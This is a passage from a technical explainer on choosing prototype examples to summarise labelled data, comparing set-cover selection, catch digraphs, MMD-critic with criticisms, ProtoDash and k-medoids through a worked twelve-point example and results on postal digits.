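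The usual greedy algorithm for set cover picks the candidate with the lowest cost per newly covered example, which guarantees a total cost within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. Bien and Tibshirani instead pick the candidate with the largest difference between the number of newly covered examples and the cost, and report that in their experience this does about as well on the objective. The difference rule does worse in some constructed cases. Suppose one ball covers seven members of the class and three examples from other classes, while three other balls could together cover the same seven members and nothing from other classes. If the best of those three covers three members, it improves the objective by 3 − λ, against 4 − λ for the large, impure ball. The difference rule therefore takes the impure ball and stops with three errors, whereas the ratio rule would have taken the three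 clean balls.

### The twelve-point dataset

With a radius of 2.5 and a penalty of 1/12 per prototype, two candidates tie in the first step. The example at 2 covers five members of class A, the example at 8 covers all five of class B, and neither covers anything from the other class. Each would improve the objective by 5 − 0 − 1/12, or about 4.92. The algorithm can add them in either order because the classes don't affect each other. The example at 4, the closest in class A to the mean, would improve the objective by only 3 − 1 − 1/12, or about 1.92.

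In the third step, 14 and 15 tie with an improvement of 2 − 1/12, because each covers both members of the far pair. The algorithm takes one of them. Every example is now covered and any further prototype would make the objective worse by at least 1/12, so the algorithm stops with an objective of 3/12. No list of prototypes does better, because class A doesn't fit in one ball and leaving even one example uncovered adds 1 to the objective.

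The result depends heavily on the radius:

| Radius | Prototypes for class A | Prototypes for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | all seven examples | all five examples |
| 2.5 | 2, and either 14 or 15 | 8 |
| 4.5 | 0 or 1, and 15 | 9 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 10 |

At a radius of 1 or less, each ball contains only its own centre. Choosing any example then gives an improvement of 1 − 1/12, so the algorithm keeps all twelve. At a radius of 4.5, the ball around 2 reaches the class B example at 6, so the algorithm chooses a point further out, at 0 or 1. At 6.5, the ball around 15 contains two members of class A and two of class B. Choosing 15 would give no improvement, so the far pair has no prototype.

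So the method picks central examples only if the radius suits the size of the clusters. With a radius of 1.5, the greedy choice causes a different problem. The examples at 1, 2 and 3 each cover three members of class A. If the algorithm happens to start with 1 or 3, one more prototype completes the cluster. But if it starts with 2, the most central, it leaves 0 and 4 uncovered on opposite sides and needs two more.

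### Results on the postal digits

Bien and Tibshirani tested the method on 7,291 training images of postal digits, using tangent distance, which discounts slant and line thickness. They tried a range of radii and measured how well each set of prototypes classified 2,007 separate test images. The lowest error was 2.49%, with 3,372 prototypes, compared with 3.09% for the nearest-neighbour rule using all 7,291 training images.

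Bien and Tibshirani caution that the lowest point on a curve of test errors is a biased estimate, because when many radii are tried and the best is reported, some of the advantage is luck with these particular test images. The gap is also small, at 50 errors against 62. Hastie and Simard had earlier reported 2.6% for the nearest-neighbour rule on the same data, or about 52 errors, and Bien and Tibshirani suggest that the two teams may have got different results because they computed tangent distance differently. Bien and Tibshirani also draw the safer conclusion that, over a wide range of radii, the method does about as well as the full training set with far fewer images.

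The number of prototypes per digit was very uneven:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1,194 | 1,005 | 731 | 658 | 652 | 556 | 664 | 645 | 542 | 644 |
| Prototypes | 493 | 7 | 661 | 551 | 324 | 486 | 217 | 101 | 378 | 154 |

Seven prototypes were enough for 1,005 images of "1", while 1,194 images of "0" needed 493. People write a 1 in much the same way, and the average distance between two 1s was less than half the average for any other digit. With k-medoids, an analyst has to choose the number of prototypes for each class in advance. With covering, the numbers follow from the radius and give a rough measure of how much each class varies.

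The number of prototypes in a class is only a rough measure of the class's variety, because it also depends on overlap with other classes. An example never becomes a prototype if its ball contains too many examples of other classes, so a class that overlaps with others can have too few prototypes to represent its variety. In an experiment with 1,708 proteins, some groups of similar proteins had no prototype because each member was too close to many proteins of the other class.

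### Do 3,372 prototypes explain anything?

At ten seconds per image, a person would need more than nine hours to look through 3,372 prototypes. After the first 458, every prototype the algorithm added covered only itself. These 2,914 images improve the classifier, but they are not typical examples of their classes.

If the penalty per prototype, λ, is greater than 1, the algorithm never adds an example that covers only itself. With λ = 6, it stops after 88 prototypes, which Bien and Tibshirani show as images. Above each image, they print how many previously uncovered training images it covers correctly and how many it covers wrongly. The first prototype is a 1 that covers 986 of the 1,005 images of 1s, plus four images of other digits that look very similar. In another display, they place similar prototypes near each other and enlarge those that cover more examples.

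A person can take in 88 images with such notes in a few minutes, but the 2.49% error rate is for the full list. Bien and Tibshirani found in 2009 that the short list misclassifies 276 test images that the full list gets right. Since the full list makes 50 errors, the short list must make between 276 and 326, or 14% to 16%. The experiment supports the claims that a long list classifies well and that a short list is readable, but it doesn't show that a readable list can classify nearly as well as the full data.

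The conflict comes partly from choosing the radius by accuracy. On six smaller datasets, Bien and Tibshirani chose it by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to test each radius. On a heart disease dataset, using four prototypes gave an error of 13.3%, compared with 23.3% when using all 180 training patients. On a wine dataset, four prototypes gave an error of 11.9%, compared with 3.4% for all 119 training examples. For spoken vowels, the chosen radius was so small that the method kept all 352 training examples, and so provided no summary.

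Seldon's software also selects the radius by accuracy, but the user can set a maximum number of prototypes. For an overview, it seems sensible to first limit the list to as many prototypes as people will look at, and then report its accuracy.

### Balls of different sizes

A single radius rarely suits every class. For example, the radius that reduced the 1s to seven prototypes kept 90% of the 2s. An older method, the class cover catch digraph, gives each ball its own radius. *Classification Using Class Cover Catch Digraphs* (Priebe, Marchette and DeVinney, 2003) built a classifier from it, and Bien and Tibshirani describe their own method as very similar.

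Choosing prototypes by covering each class is based on the class cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of balls that contains every member of one class and no member of the other. Cannon and Cowen's original version used balls of equal size. In a catch digraph, each ball instead extends as far as the nearest example of another class. A digraph is a set of points connected by arrows, and here an arrow runs from each example to every member of its class inside its ball. Two examples may be connected in only one direction. In class A, for instance, the ball around 0 has a radius of 6 and contains 4, but the ball around 4 has a radius of 2 and doesn't contain 0.

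The prototypes are a small set of examples whose arrows reach all the others. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the example whose arrows reach the most remaining members of the class, then removes those members. Manukyan and Ceyhan (2019), in *Classification of Imbalanced Data with a Geometric Digraph Family*, prove that the resulting list is at most on the order of log n times as long as the shortest possible one.

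In the twelve-point dataset, the examples at 0, 1 and 2 each catch the entire larger cluster, so the method can't tell the edge of the cluster from its middle. For classification this does little harm, because the classifier divides the distance to each prototype by that prototype's radius r(x):

$$\rho(z, x) = \frac{d(z, x)}{r(x)}.$$

Suppose the prototypes are 0, with a radius of 6, and 8, with a radius of 4. By plain distance, the boundary between them would be at 4, which is a member of class A. Dividing each distance by the prototype's radius moves the boundary to 4.8, where 4.8/6 equals 3.2/4, and every example in the two facing clusters gets the right label. But a person who sees only the prototypes, without their radii, would take 0 for a typical member of class A.

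Bien and Tibshirani also object that a large region belonging entirely to one class gets a single large ball, even if its members vary in interesting ways. If no other digit looked like a 0, one 0 could represent all the 0s, and the overview would lose the different ways people write it. With a fixed radius, every covered example is within that distance of a prototype. Manukyan and Ceyhan, who are interested in classification, see the large balls as an advantage because the balls reduce an overrepresented class to a few prototypes, and their radii preserve some information about the discarded examples.

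Balls that exclude every outsider are also sensitive to noise. One mislabelled example at 2.5 would cut the radius around 2 from 4 to 0.5. DeVinney, Priebe and colleagues (2002), in *Random Walks and Catch Digraphs in Classification*, therefore let each ball grow while keeping a running score, which rises by one for each member of the class and falls by one for each outsider. The radius is the one at which the score is highest. (If the classes differ in size, they weight the score to compensate.)

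They compared this with a version that allows the same number of outsiders in every ball. In a simulation with two overlapping classes of 500 examples each, the adaptive balls needed about 25 prototypes in total and the other version about 137. Their error rates were nearly the same, at 15.3% and 15.4%, compared with 19.9% for the nearest-neighbour rule and about 12.1% for the best possible classifier. A person could look at 25 prototypes, although this problem had only two features. The adaptive balls also take longer to compute. According to Manukyan and Ceyhan, the time grows with the cube of the number of examples instead of the square.

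When people will read the list of prototypes, the greedy step can also favour central examples. *Outlier Detection with Cluster Catch Digraphs* (2024) describes a variant that ranks candidates by how many examples each one covered at the start, rather than by how many of those are still uncovered, so the prototypes lie closer to the centres of clusters.

Bien and Tibshirani offer a compromise between fixed and varying radii. Their program accepts any measure of distance, including one based on ranks. With ranks, every ball contains the same number of training examples, so balls are wider where examples are sparser. With five examples per ball, the method still chooses 2 and 8 in the twelve-point dataset. But the five examples nearest to 14, counting 14 itself, are 14, 15, 10, 9 and 8, and the ball around 15 contains the same five. Either ball would cover two members of class A and three of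 class B, so the far pair again has no prototype.

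## How are prototypes chosen to match the distribution of the data?

The covering method needs only one prototype for a region, whether it holds ten examples or a thousand. Kim and colleagues instead choose prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the data, so when many prototypes are chosen, crowded regions get more of them than sparse ones. Their method, MMD-critic, requires a kernel and a number of prototypes, whereas covering requires a radius. After choosing the prototypes, MMD-critic selects criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

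### Maximum mean discrepancy

The simplest way to compare two sets of examples is to compare their averages, but very different sets can have the same average. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many averages at once. A function φ turns each example into a longer list of numbers, for instance its value, its square and its cube. MMD is the distance between the average list for one set and the average list for the other. For a dataset x₁, …, xₙ and prototypes z₁, …, zₘ,

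$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi(z_j)\Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

A computer never has to produce these lists, which may be infinitely long. Multiplying out the square leaves only products of the form φ(a)·φ(b), and a kernel gives each product directly, as k(a, b). The formula becomes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i,z_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(z_i,z_j).$$

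The first term is the average similarity within the data, the second is twice the average similarity between the data and the prototypes, and the third is the average similarity among the prototypes. If every example is a prototype, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero. The kernel has to be positive definite, which guarantees that the discrepancy is never negative.

The kernel determines which differences between two sets MMD measures. With one feature and the kernel k(a, b) = ab, φ(x) is just x, and MMD is the difference between the two means. The best single prototype for class A would then be the example at 4, at the edge of its cluster. DEEL's *Prototypes*, the documentation of a current software library, points out that a Gaussian kernel takes every power of the features into account. MMD then measures differences in spread and shape as well as in the means.

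MMD can also be understood through kernel density estimation. It measures how far apart two density curves are, one estimated from the full dataset and the other from the prototypes alone, both with the same kernel.

### Closeness minus redundancy

The first term of MMD² doesn't depend on the prototypes. Kim and colleagues subtract MMD² from it, which turns the problem into finding the set S of prototypes with the largest value of

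$$J(S) = \underbrace{\frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)}_{\text{closeness}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)}_{\text{redundancy}}.$$

The closeness term is twice the average density estimate at the prototypes, so it is larger when the prototypes lie in dense regions. Maximising this term alone would select 1, 2 and 3 from class A. The redundancy term prevents this by subtracting the average similarity among the prototypes, including each prototype's similarity to itself.

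MMD-critic selects prototypes greedily. Applied to class A with the kernel max(0, 1 − distance/3), it starts at the densest example, because redundancy is 1 for any single prototype. That example is 2, with a kernel sum of 3 and an objective of 2 × 3/7 − 1, or −0.143. The candidates for second place score as follows:

| Second prototype, after 2 | Closeness | Redundancy | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0.810 | 0.833 | −0.024 |
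| 0 or 4 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.048 |
| 14 or 15 | 0.667 | 0.500 | **0.167** |

The examples at 14 and 15 have the lowest closeness, but the method still picks its second prototype from the small cluster because they have no similarity to the example at 2. The third prototype is the example at 0 or 4, which raises J to 0.228. J is highest, at 0.320, when all seven examples are prototypes.

Greedy selection was a little lucky to choose a pair that covers both clusters. The pairs (1, 4) and (0, 3) also score 0.167, although both leave out the far cluster. The members of each pair are 3 apart, just far enough for their kernel similarity to be zero. MMD-critic also gives its prototypes equal weight, so a prototype at 14 stands for half the class when only two of the seven members are near it. Covering both clusters therefore scores no better here than representing the large one twice.

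### The 63% guarantee

For some objectives, greedy selection comes with a guarantee, which requires three properties. The objective F must be zero for the empty list. It must be monotone, meaning that adding an example never lowers it. And it must be submodular, meaning that an example adds at least as much to a short list S as to any longer list T that contains S:

$$F(S\cup\{u\}) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(T\cup\{u\}) - F(T).$$

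The number of examples covered by a set of balls has all three properties, because adding a ball never lowers the number, and the more balls the set already has, the fewer uncovered examples are left for a new one to add.

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that greedy selection then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a list of m examples. At any stage, adding all m members of the best list would close the gap between the current value and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least that gap, so one of them would close at least 1/m of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After m steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original, which is less than 1/e.

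J is zero for the empty list by definition. Whether it has the other two properties depends on the kernel. Kim and colleagues prove that it does if

- no similarity is negative,
- every example has the same positive similarity k\* to itself,
- each example's similarities to all the others add up to less than k\*, and
- no two different examples have a similarity above k\*/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

The last condition is by far the strictest. For the seven examples of class A, the limit is 1/424, but neighbouring examples have a similarity of 2/3, so the kernel used above fails the condition. J is not monotone with this kernel, since adding 15 to the list of 2 and 14 lowers J from 0.167 to 0.122. For the 7,291 postal digits, the limit is about one in 388 billion. A Gaussian kernel can meet this limit only if it is so narrow that even the two most similar images are more than seven kernel widths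 apart. DEEL's *MMDCritic* recommends the Gaussian kernel because it "meets this requirement", but this is true only of such narrow kernels.

There is a second difficulty. The proof compares lists that already contain at least one prototype, but the 63% guarantee also needs the first step, from the empty list, to be an improvement. Suppose a kernel meets the conditions and k\* is 1. Different examples then have almost no similarity, the density estimate at every example is about 1/n, and any list of m prototypes has a score of about

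$$J(S) \approx \frac{2}{n} - \frac{1}{m}.$$

This is negative whenever the list is shorter than half the dataset, so every such list scores below the empty one. Adding a constant of about 1.5 to the score of every non-empty list would repair the theorem, but the guarantee would then be mostly about the constant. Under the approximation, all lists of the same length also score nearly the same, so a kernel that meets the conditions barely helps to choose between them. A kernel wide enough to pick out dense regions doesn't meet the conditions.

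The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so greedy selection may still work well without them. In class A, none of the 21 possible pairs scores higher than the one it found. Pronzato (2021) shows in *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that the error, measured by MMD, falls in proportion to 1/m as the number of selected points m grows, provided that the algorithm uses suitable step sizes, which set how much influence each new point has. This guarantee covers how fast the prototypes approach the data, but not how they compare with the best list of the same length.

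### Kernels with and without labels

Nothing in the formula for J mentions classes. Kim and colleagues tried two ways of applying it to labelled data. One uses an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the whole dataset and ignores the labels. The other multiplies the kernel by 1 if two examples share a class and by 0 if they don't:

$$k_{\text{labels}}(x_i,x_j) = \exp\bigl(-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2\bigr)\,[\,y_i=y_j\,].$$

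They call the first kernel global and the second local, which has nothing to do with global and local explanations.

If we again use the triangular kernel of width 3 on the twelve-point dataset, both kinds of kernel give 2, 8 and one of the far pair as the first three prototypes. But the kernel that ignores labels also counts the class B example at 6 towards the density at 4, which raises the kernel sum at 4 from 2 to 2.33. Where two classes overlap heavily, this can make the overlap look like a dense region and lead the method to choose a prototype there. The kernel that uses labels avoids this because it ignores examples of other classes, but unlike Bien and Tibshirani's method, it doesn't penalize a prototype for being close to another class.

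*Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* (2018) adds such a penalty. It selects documents that are typical of one group and unlike the others, by maximizing

$$-\mathrm{MMD}^2(S, \text{own group}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(S, \text{other groups}).$$

On tasks that required telling groups apart, MMD-critic did clearly worse than the methods designed for comparison. However, the extra term weakens the penalty for similar prototypes, because both discrepancies contain the redundancy term with opposite signs. The penalty shrinks as λ grows and disappears at λ = 1. For class A, the second prototype would then be 1 or 3, right beside the first.

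Kim and colleagues tested their prototypes on the postal digits with a nearest-prototype classifier using raw pixels. The errors were similar to or lower than those of Bien and Tibshirani's method and of k-medoids. They fell especially fast with the first few prototypes, which is encouraging because an overview has to be short.

Which kernel does better is less clear. A reviewer of Kim and colleagues' submitted paper described the kernel with labels as superior to the other methods, mainly below 1,000 prototypes. Another reviewer asked whether that kernel required the labels of the test images. It does, and it makes mistakes impossible because it sets the similarity to every prototype of a wrong class to zero. The published version applies the ordinary kernel to test images whichever kernel chose the prototypes, and there the kernel that ignores labels did slightly better.

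### Criticisms and the witness function

MMD is a single number for the whole dataset. To find the places where the prototypes fail, MMD-critic uses the witness function, the difference between the two density curves at a point x:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j).$$

A positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent the region around x, and a negative value means that they overrepresent it. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) because it is the largest difference between a function's average over the data and its average over the prototypes, among functions of limited size in a family determined by the kernel. The witness function, suitably scaled, produces this difference.

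The idea of using the witness function for criticism came from work on statistical models. In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, Lloyd and Ghahramani compared real data with data generated by a model to find where the model goes wrong. They trained a neural network to generate handwritten digits and looked at the images where the witness function showed the largest excess of generated images over real images. Several of the 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s were partly faded, while the real digits that the network underrepresented were not.

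Kim and colleagues put the prototypes in place of the model. Their criticisms are the set C of remaining examples that maximizes

$$\sum_{l\in C}\lvert f(x_l)\rvert + \log\det K_{C,C},$$

where K_{C,C} is the table of similarities among the criticisms. The determinant, a single number calculated from that table, is 1 if the criticisms have nothing in common and 0 if two of them are identical. Its logarithm therefore acts as a penalty for choosing similar criticisms. For two criticisms with similarity s, it is log(1 − s²).

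In class A with 2 as the only prototype, one would expect the first criticism to come from the far pair, which has no prototype. The values of the witness function are:

| Example | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | −0.048 | −0.286 | −0.286 | −0.048 | 0.238 | 0.238 |

The largest absolute values are at 1 and 3, so one of these is the first criticism. A single prototype at 2 makes the area around it look denser than it is, and taking the absolute value counts this excess as an error, just as it counts a missing cluster. But a person shown the example at 1 as a criticism would probably think it is unusual, when it is one of the most typical members of the class.

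The diversity term corrects this at the second step. If 1 is already a criticism, adding 3 would contribute 0.286, but the diversity term would subtract 0.118 because 1 and 3 have a similarity of 1/3. Adding 14 would contribute 0.238 with nothing subtracted, so the second criticism comes from the far pair.

*Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes a simpler rule, which takes the examples with the largest value of f and ignores those with negative values. In class A it would choose 14 or 15 at once. This rule seems better for showing people what the prototypes leave out.

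With 2 and 14 as prototypes, the witness function is 0.119 at 0 and 4, −0.095 at 15, and 0.048 at 1 and 3. The criticisms under either rule are now 0 and 4, the two ends of the larger cluster. The example at 14 changed from a possible criticism to a prototype only because one more prototype was added, so a criticism means little to someone who doesn't also see the prototypes.

Kim and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet photographs of dogs, representing each by an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes, which are easy to understand as departures from an ordinary portrait of the breed. Researchers have since applied the objective to parts of images. For example, *TraNCE* (2025) uses it to choose regions that illustrate a concept represented inside an image classifier, such as an eye or an ear.

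### Are criticisms just outliers?

One reviewer of Kim and colleagues' paper thought that the second half of the method, which selects criticisms, looked like an algorithm for selecting outliers. The paper did not compare it with any existing outlier-selection algorithm, and the reviewer called its baselines "straw-men" because they all select only prototypes. In the small pilot study, participants were most accurate when they saw criticisms as well as prototypes, but another reviewer objected that they might have done as well with criticisms chosen at random. Without these comparisons, there is no evidence that the method's way of choosing criticisms is better than a simpler one, though neither objection shows that the method fails.

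The witness function is a poor detector of isolated outliers. An example with no similarity to any other has a density estimate of 1/n, so its witness value is also 1/n, or about 0.0008 for the 1,194 postal 0s. A sizeable group of similar examples without a prototype scores far higher.

Lloyd and Ghahramani demonstrated this with 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light, two of which are far from the rest. They fitted a bell curve to the other 64 and compared it with all 66. The test found no significant difference, even though the curve explained the two extreme measurements very poorly. They do not consider this a fault, because a test sensitive to every kind of difference would be bad at detecting any one of them.

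Yet the criticisms that Kim and colleagues show for the postal digits are clearly outliers. The diversity term is a likely reason. A similarity of 0.3 to one earlier criticism lowers an example's score by 0.094, which is more than most witness values once there are many prototypes, while an isolated example receives no penalty. As the list of criticisms grows, the method will increasingly favour examples that resemble no others. If so, earlier and later criticisms have different meanings, and the earlier ones are more useful for finding a neglected cluster.

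*MARGIN* (2017) compared MMD-critic's criticisms with those of its own method, which looks for examples whose MMD scores differ sharply from their neighbours'. It trained a classifier on each set of criticisms alone and measured the errors on new images, assuming that atypical examples make bad training data. MARGIN's criticisms led to significantly more errors. However, training on mislabelled or unreadable images would also cause many errors, so the test measures how unrepresentative the criticisms are, not whether they help people understand the data.

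The witness function also becomes unreliable with many features, because it is the difference between two density estimates. Lloyd and Ghahramani therefore first reduced their data to two dimensions, even in an example with only ten. Each dog photograph is represented by 2,048 numbers, far more than in that example.

### Prototypes with weights

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, change the objective by giving each prototype its own weight. MMD-critic fixes every weight at 1/m. ProtoDash chooses the weights w together with the prototypes, by maximizing

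$$\ell(w) = \sum_{j\in S} w_j\,\mu_j - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j\in S} w_i w_j\,k(x_i,x_j), \qquad w_j \ge 0,$$

where μⱼ is the density estimate at xⱼ. This is again closeness minus redundancy, and MMD² equals a constant minus 2ℓ(w). If every weight is 1/m, 2ℓ(w) is exactly J.

The weights can't be negative. In *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights*, a revised version of the paper, Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017) explain that people would find a prototype with a negative weight very confusing.

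The algorithm repeats three steps until it has enough prototypes or the objective hardly improves:

1. Calculate the gradient for every remaining example, which is the rate at which ℓ would rise if that example received a small weight.
2. Add the example with the largest gradient.
3. Recalculate the weights of all the prototypes to make ℓ as large as possible.

The gradient for xⱼ is

$$g_j = \mu_j - \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,k(x_j,x_i),$$

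which is the witness function with the new weights in place of 1/m. ProtoDash therefore picks as its next prototype the example that the current prototypes underrepresent most. Criticisms, in this framework, are the examples farthest from the prototypes or with the smallest weights.

For class A the first prototype is again 2, the densest example, and its best weight is its density estimate, 3/7, or 0.429. The gradient is then 0.238 at 14 and 15, 0.143 at 0 and 4, and 0.095 at 1 and 3, so the second prototype is 14 or 15. Its similarity to the first is zero, so its best weight is also its density estimate, 0.238. The far pair therefore gets less weight than the larger cluster, whereas MMD-critic weights the two prototypes equally.

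The weights also break the tie between pairs of prototypes, making it better to represent both clusters than to represent the larger one twice. With the best weights, 2ℓ(w) is 0.240 for prototypes 2 and 14, which come from different clusters, and 0.227 for prototypes 1 and 4, which both come from the larger cluster.

### Weak submodularity

Adding a prototype can never lower this objective, because its weight can be zero. ProtoDash therefore avoids the difficulty with the first step, and it works with any positive definite kernel. But the objective is no longer submodular. The submodularity ratio measures how far it falls short, by comparing what the members of a set T add to a list S separately with what they add together:

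$$\gamma_{S,T} = \frac{\sum_{i\in T}\bigl(F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\bigr)}{F(S\cup T)-F(S)}.$$

An objective is submodular if this ratio is at least 1 for every pair of sets that don't overlap. If it can fall below 1 but always stays above some positive number γ, the objective is weakly submodular. In class A, suppose 2 is the only prototype and T contains 0 and 4. The ratio is 7/8, so adding both examples raises the objective by more than the sum of their separate gains. With an example on each side of 2, the method can take more weight off 2.

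Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that their objective is weakly submodular. A slower version of the method, ProtoGreedy, adds the example that improves the objective most once the weights are recalculated, and it reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible value. For ProtoDash they prove

$$F(S_{\text{ProtoDash}}) \;\ge\; \Bigl(1 - e^{-\frac{3c}{4C}\gamma}\Bigr)\,F(S_{\text{best}}).$$

The constants c and C describe how sharply the objective curves, and they depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of tables of similarities between a few examples. Similar examples make c small. Two neighbours in class A have a similarity of 2/3, which gives their table the eigenvalues 1/3 and 5/3, so c/C is at most 1/5. Even with γ at its maximum of 1, the guarantee is at most 14% of the best value. This guarantee holds for many more kernels than the one for MMD-critic, but it is weak for a dataset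 with close neighbours.

In experiments, ProtoDash performed practically as well as ProtoGreedy and ran faster. At each step, ProtoGreedy recalculates the weights for every candidate, while ProtoDash does so only for the candidate it has chosen. By DEEL's estimates, choosing 100 prototypes from 10,000 examples takes on the order of 10¹² operations with ProtoGreedy and 3 × 10⁸ with ProtoDash. The actual speedup varies from about threefold on a retailer's customer data to several orders of magnitude on handwritten digits.

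### Prototypes of one dataset from another

ProtoDash can also choose examples from one dataset to represent another. The only change is that the density estimates μⱼ are computed from the dataset being represented.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They took 1,500 images as the source of prototypes and built target sets of 5,420 other images. In some target sets all ten digits were equally common, and in others a single digit made up 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100%. Each method chose 200 prototypes from the source, and a nearest-prototype classifier used them to label the target images. ProtoDash did slightly worse than k-medoids on the balanced sets but much better as the imbalance increased, while the performance of MMD-critic and k-medoids hardly changed.

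When every image in the target set was a 3, ProtoDash chose almost only 3s as prototypes. This shows that the method adapts to its target, but it also makes the classification test very easy, because a classifier with only 3s as prototypes labels every image a 3. The versions of MMD-critic and k-medoids in the main comparison chose their prototypes without using the target set. The balanced sets are the fairer comparison for an ordinary overview of a dataset, and the weights gave no advantage over k-medoids on those sets. The classifier used the weights only to decide which prototypes to keep.

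From the retailer's roughly 80 million online customers, Gurumoorthy and colleagues selected regular customers who best represented the members of a loyalty programme. Of the 100 with the largest weights, 83 joined the programme the following year, according to the retailer's experts. Only 9,878 regular customers were known to have joined in the year before that, so the prototypes evidently resembled members.

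*SPOT* (2021) replaces MMD with optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by how far the examples in one would have to move to turn it into the other. Classifiers using SPOT's prototypes were more accurate than those using prototypes from MMD-critic or ProtoDash, for every number of prototypes tested. SPOT took 55 seconds to select prototypes from ImageNet, compared with 711 for MMD-critic and 911 for ProtoDash.

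## What goes wrong when a class has several clusters?

One prototype can represent only one cluster of a class that has several. In the twelve-point dataset, a nearest-prototype classifier that uses the densest example of each class (2 for A and 8 for B) assigns everything above 5 to class B, including 14 and 15, which belong to A. A person who has seen only the two prototypes would make the same mistakes and would have no reason to suspect that class A has a second cluster.

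Choosing a different prototype for class A doesn't help, because two prototypes on one feature produce a single boundary and class A lies on both sides of class B. If 14 replaces 2, the boundary moves to 11, and the classifier gets the far pair right but mislabels all five members of the larger cluster.

### Why the densest examples repeat one cluster

Adding the second-densest example as another prototype for class A would still leave out the smaller cluster, because that example is 1 or 3, right beside the first prototype. Choosing prototypes in order of density would take six of the seven examples to include one from the smaller cluster.

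The same thing happens in large classes. Suppose a class with two features consists of two round, bell-shaped clusters of equal width s, with n₁ members in the larger and n₂ in the smaller. At distance r from the centre of the larger cluster, the density is proportional to n₁e^(−r²/2s²). At the centre of the smaller cluster it is proportional to n₂. The two densities are equal where e^(−r²/2s²) = n₂/n₁. The share of the larger cluster that lies within r of its centre is 1 − e^(−r²/2s²), so the number of its members in denser places than any member of the smaller cluster is

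$$n_1\Bigl(1 - \frac{n_2}{n_1}\Bigr) = n_1 - n_2.$$

If the clusters have 900 and 100 members, about 800 examples from the larger one come first.

Ranking examples by density repeatedly selects prototypes from the largest cluster unless the method forces the prototypes apart, as greedy covering and MMD-critic do. K-medoids also spreads prototypes out, using only the distances between examples.

### k-medoids within each class

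To choose K prototypes instead of a single medoid, k-medoids counts only each member's distance to the nearest prototype, and looks for the set 𝒫ₗ of K members of class l that minimizes

$$\sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{X}_l}\ \min_{z \in \mathcal{P}_l} d(x_i, z),$$

where 𝒳ₗ contains all the members of the class. A second prototype beside the first hardly reduces this sum, because the remote members are still remote. In class A, with 8 as the prototype of class B, the choices compare as follows:

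| Choice for class A | Prototypes | Total distance | Errors on the 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densest example | 2 | 31 | 2 |
| Two densest examples | 2, and 1 or 3 | 29 or 27 | 2 |
| Two medoids | 2, and 14 or 15 | **7** | **0** |

The best pair that leaves out the far cluster is 1 and 4, with a total of 24.

The standard algorithm, partitioning around medoids, first adds prototypes greedily. In class A it starts with the single medoid, 3, for a total of 30, and then adds 14 or 15, which lowers the total to 8. It then tries swapping each prototype for an example that isn't a prototype. Replacing 3 with 2 lowers the total to 7, and no further swap improves it.

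A simpler algorithm assigns every member to its nearest prototype, finds the medoid of each resulting group, and repeats. It can get stuck on a poor set of prototypes. If it reaches 1 and 4, the groups are {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 14, 15}. In the second group, 4 and 14 both have a total distance of 22, so switching to 14 wouldn't reduce the total. The algorithm therefore stays at 4, and 14 and 15 are left without a prototype near them.

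Bien and Tibshirani compared their own method with k-medoids, run on each class separately. Run this way, k-medoids ignores distances to other classes, so class B has no effect on the prototypes of class A. This does no harm when the classes are well separated. But suppose class A had examples at 0, 1, 2, 14, 15 and 16, plus a stray one at 8, in the middle of class B. With one prototype per class, k-medoids would choose the stray for class A, because its total distance to the other class A examples is 42 and the next lowest total is 48.

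Bien and Tibshirani demonstrated the problem with simulated data that had two features and three overlapping classes, each a mixture of ten bell-shaped clusters. K-medoids produced an erratic boundary between the classes, while their covering method captured its shape. Because the covering method avoids prototypes near other classes, it can leave a whole cluster without one.

### Subgroups that share a label

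Handwritten 4s are a familiar multimodal class because some writers join the strokes at the top and others leave them open, with little in between. Labels on medical images can hide larger differences. A "lung cancer" label covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for such unrecognized subgroups, which can affect how well a classifier performs.

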